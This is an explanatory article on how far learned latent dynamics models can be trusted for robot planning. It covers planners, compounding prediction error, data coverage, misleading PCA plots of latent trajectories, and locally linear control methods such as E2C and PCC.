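# How far learned latent dynamics models can be trusted for planning and control

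## How an agent plans with a learned latent model

A latent dynamics model is a learned function that predicts how a compressed description of a scene, called the latent state, will change when an agent acts in the scene. The latent state is a set of numbers that a neural network computes from an observation such as a camera image. An agent can use the model to simulate actions and compare the predicted results with its goal before it moves. Robotics researchers use these models for navigation and for pushing, grasping and placing objects.

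The network that compresses and the function that predicts together form a world model. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The idea became influential in deep learning after David Ha and Schmidhuber showed in 2018 that an agent could learn entirely inside simulations generated by its own network.

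Some world models keep learning while the agent acts, while others learn offline from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for offline learning in *DINO-WM*. They say that a model that learns online is accurate only around the behaviour it helped to optimise and needs retraining for every new task, whereas one offline model can serve many tasks if its data has sufficient coverage. Coverage is the main difficulty, because a planner considers actions that nobody recorded, and the agent cannot check the predictions for them before it acts.

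### The planning loop

Suppose an agent controls a small pusher and has to slide a T-shaped block across a table until the scene matches a target image. The agent receives camera images as it moves the pusher. It gets no reward signal, and the target image is its only description of the task.

The agent's world model has two parts. The encoder E turns an image into a latent state z. The predictor P takes a latent state and an action a, such as a small movement to the left, and estimates the next latent state. To train P, researchers encode recorded images and adjust P until P(z(t), a(t)) is close to the encoding of the image that came next, usually by minimising the squared distance between the two. Many predictors also receive a few earlier latent states, because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. When Zhou and colleagues tested their predictor on the block-pushing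 task, the success rate was 76% with one frame, 88% with two and 92% with three.

To look further ahead, the agent chains predictions into a rollout. It encodes the current image as ẑ(0), picks an action a(0) and computes ẑ(1) = P(ẑ(0), a(0)). It then feeds ẑ(1) back into P with a second action to get ẑ(2), and continues to ẑ(H), where H is the horizon. From the second step on, P's input is its own previous output, including any error, whereas in one-step training the input is always the encoding of a real image.

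The agent also encodes the target image as g and scores each rollout by the latent goal cost C = ‖ẑ(H) − g‖², the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal. A low cost means the predicted scene resembles the target in the respects the encoder preserves.

The planner then searches for the actions with the lowest cost. The usual choice is the cross-entropy method (CEM). The settings below come from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for comparing world models on equal terms:

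1. Draw 300 random action sequences from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Roll each sequence out through P and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 cheapest sequences, the "elites".
4. Set the mean and spread of the distribution to those of the elites, and draw again.

After 30 rounds, the planner returns the mean sequence. Each prediction covers five simulator steps, so a plan of five predictions reaches 25 simulator steps ahead. One plan takes 9,000 rollouts, or 45,000 predictions, so speed in latent space matters.

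The agent can instead use gradient descent. Since P is a neural network, the agent can compute how C would change with each action and adjust every action slightly to lower the cost. This needs far fewer rollouts than CEM, but it only follows the slope from the initial action sequence, while CEM samples widely before narrowing its search.

Model predictive control (MPC) can be used with either method. The agent executes only the first part of the plan, takes a new image, encodes it and plans again, so that errors in the old rollout do not carry over. How much this corrects depends on how often the agent replans. In the protocol of Maes and colleagues, the agent has 50 steps in total and executes all 25 steps of a plan before replanning, so it can correct its plan only once.

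### The test tasks, and how the planners do on them

Five simulated tasks recur in this research.

- Push-T is the block-pushing task above; the pusher and the block must both end up where the goal image has them.
- Wall is a flat world of two rooms, in which the agent has to reach a goal in the other room through a door.
- Two-Room, a simple navigation task of the same kind, is part of the platform of Maes and colleagues.
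- PointMaze has a ball with inertia, which the agent moves through a maze by applying forces.
- OGBench-Cube comes from a benchmark for learning to reach goals from offline data; a simulated robot arm has to move cubes into a given arrangement.

For Push-T, Zhou and colleagues made 18,500 trajectories by replaying expert demonstrations with varying amounts of noise. For Wall and PointMaze they used about 2,000 trajectories each of purely random movement. Their comparison of planners, all with the same world model, gave these success rates:

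| Planner | PointMaze | Push-T | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, whole plan executed | 80% | 86% | 74% |
| Gradient descent, whole plan executed | 22% | 28% | not reported |
| CEM inside MPC | 98% | 90% | 96% |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so chance alone can move it by several points. The gain from replanning on Push-T could therefore be noise, but the gap between CEM and gradient descent is too large to be. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found that CEM beat gradient descent on Push-T, Wall and PointMaze. Gradient descent got stuck in local minima, which are action sequences that no small change improves even though much better ones exist. On the simulated robot-arm tasks of the Metaworld benchmark, where the arm can approach the goal greedily, a gradient method did best.

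Success rates can be compared more safely within one study than between papers. Terver and colleagues measured success rates of 66% for DINO-WM on Push-T and 64% on Wall, averaged over several training epochs and three training runs, whereas DINO-WM's developers reported 90% and 96%.

Test results also depend on how researchers choose starts and goals. Maes and colleagues take both from the same recorded trajectory, with the goal 25 steps after the start. This guarantees that the goal is reachable, so any failure comes from the model or the planner. It also keeps the test close to the training data.

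### Where the encoder comes from

There are three common ways to get an encoder. The first is to train an autoencoder, in which the encoder compresses an image and a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the result. A variational autoencoder encodes each image as a probability distribution over latent states, with a penalty that keeps this distribution close to a simple Gaussian. Rebuilding the image forces the latent state to retain detail, including detail irrelevant to the task. The second way is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which drops the decoder and trains the encoder and predictor together to predict the next latent state. This training can collapse, meaning that the encoder maps every image to the same vector. Prediction is then perfect, but every plan appears to reach the goal. To prevent this, PLDM, an earlier JEPA, adds several training terms,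 including some that keep the latent values varied and uncorrelated, while LeWorldModel (2026) uses a single penalty that pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution. The third way is to take an existing encoder and leave it unchanged, so it cannot collapse. DINO-WM does this with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and trains only the predictor.

The choice of image representation affects success on some tasks more than others. On Push-T, Zhou and colleagues reached 90% with DINOv2's separate features for each of 196 image patches, 44% with the single summary vector that DINOv2 also provides, and 42% and 20% with two other pretrained networks. On PointMaze, all four reached at least 94%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap on Push-T to a single vector losing the spatial detail that pushing requires. This is plausible for pretrained encoders, but it does not hold in general.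 LeWorldModel also uses one vector per image, learned on the task's own data, and Maes and colleagues measured 94% for it on Push-T, against 92% for DINO-WM.

### Smooth, linear and straight

Researchers recommend latent spaces for being smooth, linear or straight. The words sound related, and each describes something different.

The Lipschitz constant L measures the predictor's smoothness, or how far it can pull two nearby states apart. It is the largest value of ‖P(z₁, a) − P(z₂, a)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖ over all pairs of latent states and all actions. Under the same action, the distance between two states never grows if L = 1 but can double at every step if L = 2. A second constant would measure how strongly the prediction responds to a change of action.

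When the latent dynamics are linear, the next latent state is a fixed matrix times the current state plus another fixed matrix times the action: z(t+1) = A·z(t) + B·a(t). Engineers value this form because control theory has exact and fast solutions for it.

The cosine of the angle between consecutive steps, d(t) and d(t+1), measures how straight a latent path is, where d(t) = z(t+1) − z(t) is the step from one latent state to the next. A value of 1 means the path continues in the same direction, 0 means it turns at a right angle, and −1 means it reverses. The formula in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) leaves out steps shorter than 10⁻⁶, which have no meaningful direction.

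A rotation shows that linearity, L and straightness are different properties. Suppose the latent state is a point in the plane that turns by 30 degrees around the origin at every step. The dynamics are exactly linear, because a rotation is a matrix. Distances between points stay the same, so L = 1. Each step points 30 degrees away from the one before, so the straightness is cos 30° = 0.87. Although this value is close to 1, the point returns to where it started after twelve steps.

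Now suppose each step doubles the latent state. This rule is also linear, and the path is a straight line away from the origin, with straightness 1. But L = 2, and any error doubles with each step. Nonlinear dynamics can also produce straight paths. On a number line, the nonlinear rule z(t+1) = z(t) + 1 + 0.5·sin z(t) always moves to the right, so its paths are straight, but it has L = 1.5.

On OGBench-Cube, *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) reports that LeWorldModel has the highest average straightness of the models compared, despite lower planning success. This result comes from a single task in a preprint, but it is enough to show that straightness does not guarantee reliable planning.

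### How small errors grow over a rollout

Of the three properties, smoothness has the most direct link to prediction error. Let z(t) be the true latent state after t actions and ẑ(t) the rollout's prediction, and let E(t) be the distance between them. Assume that one prediction from a true latent state is never off by more than e. The error after one more step has two sources. The predictor starts from ẑ(t) instead of z(t), which it can stretch into an error of at most L·E(t), and it adds a fresh error of at most e. Hence

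E(t+1) ≤ L·E(t) + e.

The rollout begins at the encoding of a real image, so E(0) = 0. Applying the inequality H times gives

E(H) ≤ e·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e·(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

and simply e·H when L = 1. With e = 0.01 and H = 25:

| L | Bound on the error after 25 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | about 505 |

A bound of 505 is too large to guarantee anything useful, and the actual error may be much smaller. If L is below 1, the bound never exceeds e/(1 − L), however long the rollout.

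Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general version of this bound that also covers random dynamics. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The bound can use the smaller of the model's and the environment's Lipschitz constants. It is tight for deterministic linear models, so it can't be improved without further assumptions.

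One way to keep the sum small is to take fewer, longer steps, as with the predictions that cover five simulator steps each. For H = 5 and L = 1.5 the bound is only 0.13, although a predictor that jumps further will usually have a larger e and a larger L. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019), a follow-up on the same problem, uses a function that estimates the state after a whole sequence of actions, so it never takes its own predictions as input. Another way is to train the predictor on its own rollouts. Terver and colleagues describe a trade-off in which training over more steps raises the one-step error but lowers the effective Lipschitz constant. Two-step training worked best in simulation, and six-step training worked best on recordings of real robot arms.

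The weak point of the bound is e, which Asadi and colleagues require to hold for every state and every action. In practice, researchers measure e on recorded transitions, usually as an average. The derivation above uses e at the true states that the planned actions would lead to, and if those actions take the pusher somewhere the recordings never went, nobody has measured the error there. The bound can also be derived with the environment's Lipschitz constant in place of the model's, but then e has to hold at the predicted states, which may not correspond to any real scene. A small L does not help in either case. A predictor that returned the same latent state for every input would have L = 0, but its one-step error would be large almost everywhere.

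### Straight-line distance and travelling distance

A planner can choose bad actions even with a perfect predictor if its cost function measures the wrong distance. For example, an agent might stand one metre to the left of a wall between two rooms, with its goal directly opposite, one metre to the right, and the only door five metres further along. The Euclidean distance to the goal, straight through the wall, is 2 metres, but the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path the agent can take, is about 10.2 metres.

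If the latent state holds only the agent's position, the latent goal cost is the squared Euclidean distance to the goal. Halfway to the door, the agent is 2.9 metres from the goal in a straight line, further than at the start, so a planner whose horizon ends there chooses to press the agent against the wall instead. The planner can find that the detour lowers the cost only if its rollout is long enough to go through the door and back towards the goal, but the error bound grows with rollout length. Gradient descent does worse, because every small change towards the door raises the cost.

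One remedy is a latent space in which straight-line (Euclidean) distance approximates travelling (geodesic) distance. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) claims that training an encoder to produce straight trajectories makes this approximation more reliable and planning by gradient descent better conditioned. The evidence comes from two-dimensional goal-reaching tasks.

### What the data cover

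The data support is the set of states and actions that the recordings cover well enough to learn from. A state can be within the support even if a particular action in that state is not. For example, the recordings may contain the pusher on the right of the block but never a push from there to the left. The predictor still outputs a prediction for that push, in the same format as any other.

Training on more data covers more states and actions, which improves planning more than the look of the predictions suggests. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of Push-T trajectories used for training. Planning succeeded 8% of the time with 200 trajectories, 48% with 1,000, 72% with 5,000 and 92% with all 18,500. Over the same range, the similarity between predicted and real images rose only from 0.949 to 0.987 on a standard measure where 1 is a perfect match. Zhou and colleagues list the need for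 sufficient coverage of states and actions as the first limitation of their method.

Distribution shift is any difference between training and use, whether in the scene's appearance, its physics or only the agent's behaviour. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues trained all models on expert trajectories. They first tested them with starts and goals that also came from expert trajectories, and LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of attempts, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%. When the starts and goals came from random movement instead, with the same block, colours and physics, LeWorldModel and PLDM both fell to 51% and DINO-WM fell to 20%.

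Monitoring prediction error, and distrusting the model when it rises, may not reveal which plans will fail. Maes and colleagues compared the errors of successful and failed attempts for LeWorldModel and PLDM, with 256 trajectories in each of four conditions progressively further from the training data. Errors grew with distance from the training data, but within each condition the errors of successes and failures largely overlapped, so a low error did not identify the plans that would work. Terver and colleagues likewise report that models able to roll out many actions faithfully can still fail at the planning task. An average error over a set of trajectories may also miss the few predictions that decide a plan. In addition, the search for the lowest cost favours action sequences whose outcomes the model predicts to be better than they are, a problem known as model exploitation.

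## Principal component analysis and trajectories that only look smooth

Latent states have too many dimensions to draw (LeWorldModel's has 192), so researchers project latent trajectories onto a plane, usually with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The result is often a smooth curve. Random motion can produce the same curve, so its smoothness does not show that the encoder has turned a stream of images into orderly dynamics. PCA can also discard directions that a planner needs, which is a problem when researchers use it to compress latent states as well as to draw them.

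### How PCA works

PCA starts from a set of latent states with d coordinates each.

1. Subtract the average state from every state.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, a d × d table with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere.
3. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that it stretches without turning. These are the principal components, and the stretch factor of each one, its eigenvalue, is the variance of the data in that direction.
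4. Keep the components with the largest eigenvalues and describe each state by its position along them.

Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. The principal components lie along the two diagonals and have variances of 9 and 1, so projecting onto the first keeps 90% of the total variance.

Principal component analysis ignores the order of the states and the actions between them. A plot of the projected points shows their order in time only when someone draws a line through them.

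Such plots are persuasive because orderly dynamics would look like this. If an encoder captured the swing of a robot arm towards a cube, its latent states would lie near a smooth curve, and PCA would show it. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* illustrates its latent trajectories with PCA plots but computes straightness in all 192 dimensions. *W2A* (2026), which trains a robot controller to imitate the compressed latent states of a video model, relies more on how the PCA output looks. It shows the first three principal components as the colours of an image, next to an image of the first three raw channels. The gripper and target objects stand out better in the PCA version. But the comparison favours PCA, because the first three components hold the most variance by construction, while the first three raw channels are an arbitrary choice.

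### Smooth curves from a random walk

Some researchers use PCA to plot how a neural network's parameters move during training. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) analysed what such plots would show if the parameters followed a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. They proved that, for a long walk in very many dimensions, component k holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance. At step t of n, the position along that component follows cos(πkt/n).

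| Component | Share of variance | Running total | Shape over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% | half a wave |
| 2 | 15% | 76% | one wave |
| 3 | 7% | 83% | one and a half waves |

Plotting two of these waves against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose coordinates each oscillate at their own frequency. For the first two components the curve is a parabola, so the walk seems to move steadily from one side of the plot to the other, turning once in the middle. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the measured waves generally matched the predicted ones to within the width of the plotted line.

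The waves arise because a walk accumulates its steps. PCA can be computed from the inner products between positions at different times. In a very high-dimensional space, two independent steps are almost at right angles, so their inner product is close to zero. The positions at times s and t share their first min(s, t) steps, so their inner product is about min(s, t) in suitable units. This value doesn't depend on the directions of the steps, so every such walk has nearly the same table of inner products. Once the average is subtracted, the eigenvectors of that table are cosines.

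The proof requires the steps to spread over many more directions than there are steps, but the effect appears with far fewer directions. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, plots random walks of increasing dimension. A 5-dimensional walk looks random, 250 points of a 25-dimensional walk look suspiciously regular, and at 500 dimensions the plotted path is smooth. While testing a sampling algorithm, the post's author and a colleague once mistook similar curves for a sign of hidden bias, although all their large-scale measurements showed the sampler to be unbiased.

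Adding a steady drift to a random walk makes its PCA projection look even more purposeful. The first component then aligns with the drift, while the others still behave like those of a random walk. A latent trajectory that moved slowly towards a goal but was otherwise pure noise would give this result.

The curve does not prove randomness either. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. During the middle of training, its projected parameters strongly resembled a random walk, apart from extra variance in the first component, but the network was learning and finished with 71% accuracy.

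### Phantom oscillations

Successive video frames resemble each other, so latent trajectories are usually smoother than a random walk. Maxwell Shinn's "Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis" (2023) deals with such data. In their commentary on Shinn's paper, "Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best" (2023), Dyer and Kording explain that PCA produces wave-shaped components from signals that are smooth in time or space, or shifted relative to each other, even if the signals don't oscillate.

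The appendix of *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how time shifts produce this artefact. Suppose many neurons respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), each with a small time shift τ. Each neuron's response is then approximately z(t) + τ·z′(t), where z′ is the slope of the signal. Although there is only one underlying signal, PCA finds a second component shaped like z′, and larger shifts add further components. Latent coordinates that respond to the same push at slightly different times could produce the same artefact.

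According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), phantom oscillations can be recognised because each principal component has its own frequency and the slower waves explain more of the variance. The paper examined a network trained on nuclear physics and argued that its PCA plots showed something else, including a split between even and odd numbers of protons. This split is better evidence than smoothness, because smooth data would place neighbouring numbers close together. For a latent trajectory, comparable evidence would be a path that closes when the robot returns to its starting position.

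Other projection methods can also mislead. Dyer and Kording cite jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to detect rotations, which has shown rotations in data that contained none.

### Why variance is a poor guide to control

Suppose a latent state has two coordinates. In the recordings, the first has a standard deviation of 10 and shrinks by 20% at every step, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.1 and grows by 20% at every step. Their variances are 100 and 0.01, so keeping one principal component preserves 99.99% of the total variance but drops the second coordinate.

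After 25 steps, the dropped coordinate has grown about 95-fold, from 0.1 to 9.5, while the first has shrunk from 10 to 0.04. A predictor trained on the first coordinate alone can be perfectly accurate, with a Lipschitz constant of 0.8, which makes the error bound for its rollouts zero. This bound is correct, but only for the compressed state, which omits the growing coordinate.

PCA would have found this growth if the recordings had followed it for 25 steps. It can miss the unstable coordinate when the recordings are short or when a skilled operator kept that coordinate small. For example, a balanced pole needs constant correction, and the person balancing it keeps its angle close to zero, so the angle varies little in the data. When a planner tries other actions, those corrections no longer keep the angle small.

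Balanced truncation, which Bruce Moore introduced in 1981, is a way of shortening a model while preserving its response to actions. It applies to linear dynamics, z(t+1) = A·z(t) + B·a(t), with outputs C·z(t), the quantities that the engineer cares about. It rates each direction by its controllability, or how far actions of limited size can move the state that way, and by its observability, or how strongly a displacement in that direction affects later outputs. Over H steps, two matrices called Gramians measure these properties:

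W_c = Σ Aᵏ B Bᵀ (Aᵀ)ᵏ and W_o = Σ (Aᵀ)ᵏ Cᵀ C Aᵏ, for k = 0 to H − 1.

The engineer changes coordinates until both matrices are diagonal and equal, then drops the directions with the smallest entries. A direction is kept if actions can reach it and the outputs depend on it, even if it varied little in the recordings.

Suppose each coordinate in the example has its own action and counts equally as an output, but the action on the growing coordinate is 1,000 times weaker. Over 25 steps, the entries are about 2.8 for the shrinking coordinate and 20.7 for the growing one, so balanced truncation keeps the coordinate that PCA discarded. The usual version sums over infinite time and requires stable dynamics, so engineers often keep all the unstable directions and truncate only the stable part.

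A planner must avoid an obstacle that moves by itself, but the method can miss it because it is not controllable. The method also requires A and B, which can only be approximated around one state for a nonlinear neural predictor.

A high-variance component can also reflect something irrelevant to the task. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) examined the features of DINOv2 and two other pretrained image networks in PointMaze, and in all three the first principal component mostly followed the background and distracting objects. *JEPA-Bisim* warns that this may not hold for every encoder or environment.

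### When fewer dimensions help planning

A planner can still benefit from using fewer dimensions. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* used a learned projection to reduce the 384 features of each DINOv2 image patch to 2, 8, 32 or 128. Planning by gradient descent succeeded most often with 8 or 32 features. Two were too few, and 128 consistently lowered the success rate. Since all 196 patches remained, even the version with 8 features per patch kept 1,568 numbers per image.

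In driving, compression mainly makes planning faster. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a projection together with the predictor that left a sixteenth of the patches and a quarter of the features. Planning became about 100 times faster without losing performance. Rolling out 256 candidate trajectories over eight frames took 0.8 seconds. With 8,192 candidates and goals averaging 20 metres away, the chosen trajectory ended 2.8 metres from the recorded one. That error is most of the width of a lane, so the result is stronger evidence for compression than for driving by this method.

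*LeFlow* (2026) limits the harm from compression by checking its plans with the original, uncompressed dynamics model. It compresses DINO-WM's patch features into a vector of 512 numbers, uses the vector to propose paths on Push-T, and converts the paths into actions for the model to check. Details missing from the vector may lead to poor proposals, but those details are still available when the model checks the actions.

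These three studies learned their compression with neural networks, so they do not show that PCA would do as well. *VFMF* (2025) directly compared PCA with a variational autoencoder for forecasting, though not for planning. With the same number of latent dimensions, PCA severely degraded the image features, while the autoencoder preserved them well and gave better forecasts.

The number of dimensions a model uses also depends on whether one measures its latent states or the steps between them. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* analysed these steps in 100 trajectories of OGBench-Cube. Unlike PCA, its transition-subspace analysis does not subtract the average step before applying a singular value decomposition. It counts the components needed for 95% of the steps' total squared length. The average was 17 for LeWorldModel, 30.2 for a model trained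 to recover the action from two successive latent states, and 32.8 for a version that also learned to match measured physical states. Their planning success rates were 74%, 85% and 87%, respectively.

LeWorldModel's steps were also the straightest of the three, and an extreme case shows how having few dimensions can raise straightness. If all steps lie on one line, each step either continues in the previous direction or reverses it. With 90 continuations and 10 reversals, the average straightness is still 0.8. But lower straightness does not necessarily lead to more success. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* added a straightening penalty to LeWorldModel and raised both straightness and success on the same task.

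Working with steps avoids the random-walk artefact because the steps of a random walk are independent and do not accumulate into waves. A high count does not by itself show that a model is good, since pure noise spreads over all available directions and would score higher than any of the three models. The count is informative only alongside a test of whether the steps follow from the actions.

### Tests that a smooth artefact fails

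The easiest test of a PCA plot is a random-walk control. It shuffles the steps of the real latent trajectory, gives each a random sign, adds them up into a new trajectory and repeats the PCA. If the new curve looks like the original, the plot is not evidence of dynamics.

The control has to preserve the way steps accumulate. One reader of *the purposeful drunkard* suggests comparing the eigenvalues with those of permuted data. But if the permutation scrambles each coordinate separately, it destroys the smoothness, and even a random walk, with 61% of its variance in one component, looks structured by comparison. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* computed components on one part of its brain recordings, measured their variance on the rest, and compared the result with 10,000 shuffles of the neurons' identities. Testing on held-out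 data guards against components that fit one sample by chance, but phantom waves can recur in any new sample that is equally smooth.

Held-out rollouts test the dynamics themselves. Researchers train the predictor on some trajectories, roll it out on others, and compare each prediction with the encoding of the real image. They should also compare the predictor's error with that of a forecast that nothing changes. In a smooth latent space this forecast has a low error one step ahead, so a low error alone doesn't show that the predictor has learned the dynamics. For a random walk with no drift, no predictor can beat the no-change forecast on average.

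*DUET-DINO* (2026) made such a comparison for only one robot reach, measuring the actual and predicted change in latent features at each step. The features of two image encoders, DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, changed by similar amounts, but the predictor built on V-JEPA 2 underestimated the changes in features from the wrist camera. A plot of the encoded trajectory would not have shown this error, because the error was in the predictor.

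A predictor can ignore actions and still produce accurate held-out rollouts. If an expert always pushes a block the same way, the predictor can learn what usually comes next without learning what the push does. Researchers can test for this by returning a simulator to the same state, executing two different actions, and comparing the real difference between the resulting latent states with the predicted difference. A predictor that ignores actions predicts the same latent state for both, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

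## Autoencoders trained for locally linear control

PCA compresses existing latent states without using information about actions. Between 2015 and 2020, several research groups adapted the encoder's training for control. They trained an autoencoder and a predictor together so that the effect of an action would be almost linear near any latent state. A controller can then calculate good actions with a formula instead of sampling thousands of candidates, as the cross-entropy method does.

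### Embed to Control

Watter, Springenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Embed to Control*, introduced E2C, a model that learns from separate transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image. Its encoder is that of a variational autoencoder, so it gives a mean and a variance for each latent coordinate. A second network, the transition network, takes a latent state z and outputs two matrices and a vector, A(z), B(z) and o(z). The predicted next latent state is

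z′ = A(z)·z + B(z)·a + o(z).

For a fixed z, this prediction is exactly linear in the action a. The matrices depend on z, so the model can still describe a nonlinear system such as a swinging pendulum.

The training loss adds up four terms:

- the error of the current image, decoded from z;
- the error of the next image, decoded from z′;
- the usual variational penalty;
- a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted distribution of the next latent state and the encoder's distribution for the real next image. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero when they match.

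Without the last term, the decoder could turn z′ into the right image even though the encoder never maps any image to z′. The one-step prediction would look perfect, but the next step of the rollout would start from a point unlike any the predictor was trained on.

### Iterative linear-quadratic control

E2C's controller is the iterative linear-quadratic regulator (iLQR). It needs a cost that is quadratic in the latent state and the action, and E2C uses the distance to the encoded goal image plus a penalty on large actions:

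c(z, a) = (z − g)ᵀ R_z (z − g) + aᵀ R_a a,

where the matrices R_z and R_a set the weights. The procedure improves one action sequence step by step.

1. Roll out the current actions to get a reference trajectory.
2. At each point of the trajectory, replace the dynamics with a linear approximation.
3. Work backwards from the last step. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the cheapest remaining cost is also quadratic, so the best change of action has the closed form δa = k + K·δz, where δz is the deviation from the reference state.
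4. Roll out the changed actions to get a new reference trajectory, and repeat.

In a one-step, one-dimensional example, the current plan takes action 0 and leads to a latent state of 2, the goal is 3, and each unit of action adds 0.5 to the state. With an action penalty of 0.25·a², the cost is (0.5·a − 1)² + 0.25·a². Setting its slope to zero gives a = 1, which halves the cost from 1 to 0.5. The controller finds this action without trying any others, but because it only improves the plan it started from, it can get stuck in a local minimum, as gradient descent can.

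On most tasks, E2C used model predictive control with a horizon of ten steps and replanned after every action. For the two larger tasks, Watter and colleagues used approximate inference control, an algorithm related to iLQR, and found that iLQR did about as well.

### E2C's tasks and results

The four simulated tasks each had between 3,000 and 30,000 training transitions. The first was to move an agent across a plane with six obstacles, using a two-dimensional latent state. The second was to swing up and balance a pendulum, using three latent dimensions. The last two, which each used eight latent dimensions, were to keep a pole from falling off balance on a cart, starting from almost perfect balance, and to straighten all the joints of a three-link arm.

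The baselines changed one part of the method at a time. These are the success rates:

| Model | Plane | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2C | 100% | 90% | 93% | 90% |
| Nonlinear predictor, linearised only for planning | 97% | 63% | 63% | 40% |
| One matrix for the whole latent space | 100% | 0% | failed | failed |
| E2C without the KL term on the next state | not reported | 0% | 0% | 0% |
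| Variational autoencoder with a slowness penalty, predictor trained afterwards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The slowness penalty in the last row pulls the encodings of successive images together, which makes latent trajectories smoother, but it did not make control possible. Image quality did not predict control performance either. On the pendulum, a plain variational autoencoder had an image loss of 7.5, compared with 84.0 for E2C, yet never succeeded.

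The control cost of E2C's executed plans was 24% to 57% higher than that of plans made with the true equations of motion. The results on the plane come from only five start positions and those on the other tasks from 30, but the gap between 90% and 0% is far too large to be chance. Separately trained encoders do not fail in every system, however, since DINO-WM also trains its predictor after the encoder and plans well.

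### What E2C leaves open

A(z) in E2C's formula need not be the slope of the dynamics, even though the formula looks like a linear approximation. For example, the one-dimensional rule z′ = z² fits E2C's form exactly with A(z) = z and no other terms. At z = 1 this gives A = 1, while the true slope is 2. If a controller keeps A fixed at 1 and moves to z = 1.1, it predicts z′ = 1.1. The true result is 1.21, and the tangent at z = 1 gives 1.2.

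E2C's training discourages this to some extent. The transition network computes the matrices from a random sample of the latent state, but the model applies them to the mean, so they have to work a short distance from the sample. That distance depends on the variance the encoder happens to learn. Levine, Chow and colleagues point out in *Prediction, Consistency, Curvature* (2019) that E2C cannot control curvature separately, because a single term mixes prediction and local linearity.

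A second problem is that E2C's loss measures how well the model explains a pair of images, while planning requires predicting the second image from the first. *Robust Locally-Linear Controllable Embedding* (2017) introduced RCE, a model trained directly for this conditional prediction. It reports better prediction and planning than E2C on four tasks, and a sharp drop in E2C's performance when noise disturbs the dynamics. However, RCE uses state-dependent matrices like E2C's, and its loss has no term that ties predicted latent states to encoded ones.

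### The three conditions of PCC

Levine and colleagues began by asking how much worse the controller's plan could be than the best possible one. Their bound on this gap grows with the square of the planning horizon and with the square root of a sum of three losses. Their method, PCC, is named after these losses, which are prediction, consistency and curvature. It replaces E2C's matrices with an ordinary nonlinear predictor f(z, a).

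The model encodes the current image, applies the action and decodes the result, and the prediction loss is low when this assigns a high probability to the real next image. This loss prevents the encoder from discarding the information needed to distinguish one outcome from another.

The consistency loss is the KL divergence between the encoding of the real next image and the predicted next latent state. It keeps rollouts close to the latent states that real images produce, which matters because the planner chains predictions without decoding them.

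The curvature loss prevents a different failure, in which the predictor is accurate but the controller's linear approximation of it is not. It adds small random perturbations ε_z and ε_a to the state and the action and measures the squared error of the first-order Taylor approximation:

R = average of ‖f(z + ε_z, a + ε_a) − f(z, a) − (∂f/∂z · ε_z + ∂f/∂a · ε_a)‖².

The perturbations are Gaussian with standard deviation δ, which was 0.1 in the experiments. The derivatives are the slopes of f at (z, a), although in practice PCC computes them at the perturbed point and extrapolates back. If f is linear, R is zero for every δ. This transition curvature is a property of the predictor, whereas straightness measures how much a latent path bends over time.

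### How far a controller can move before linearising again

In one dimension, if the second derivative of f never exceeds M in absolute value, the linear approximation errs by at most M·d²/2 after a step of length d. With M = 2, the error is at most 0.01 for a step of 0.1 and 0.25 for a step of 0.5. For z′ = z², the error equals the bound in both cases. The tangent at z = 1 gives 1.2 at z = 1.1 and 2 at z = 1.5, while the true values are 1.21 and 2.25.

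Solving the same formula for d shows that, to keep the error within a tolerance τ, the controller can move at most √(2τ/M) before it has to linearise again. For τ = 0.01, this distance is 0.1 when M = 2 and 0.2 when M = 0.5, so a quarter of the curvature allows twice the distance. iLQR linearises again after every pass, which corrects small errors. But if one pass moves the trajectory too far, the new actions can perform worse than the old ones, even though the linear approximation predicted an improvement.

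A large δ requires nearly linear dynamics over much of the latent space, which conflicts with accurate prediction of a nonlinear system. A small δ is easier to satisfy, but then the bound holds only if the reference trajectory lies within about δ of the best one. Nobody can check this condition beforehand, because doing so requires knowing the best trajectory.

The value of M also depends on the units of the latent space. Multiplying every latent coordinate by ten divides the second derivative by ten, but the same physical movement then covers ten times the latent distance. PCC includes a weak variational penalty because no other term fixes the scale.

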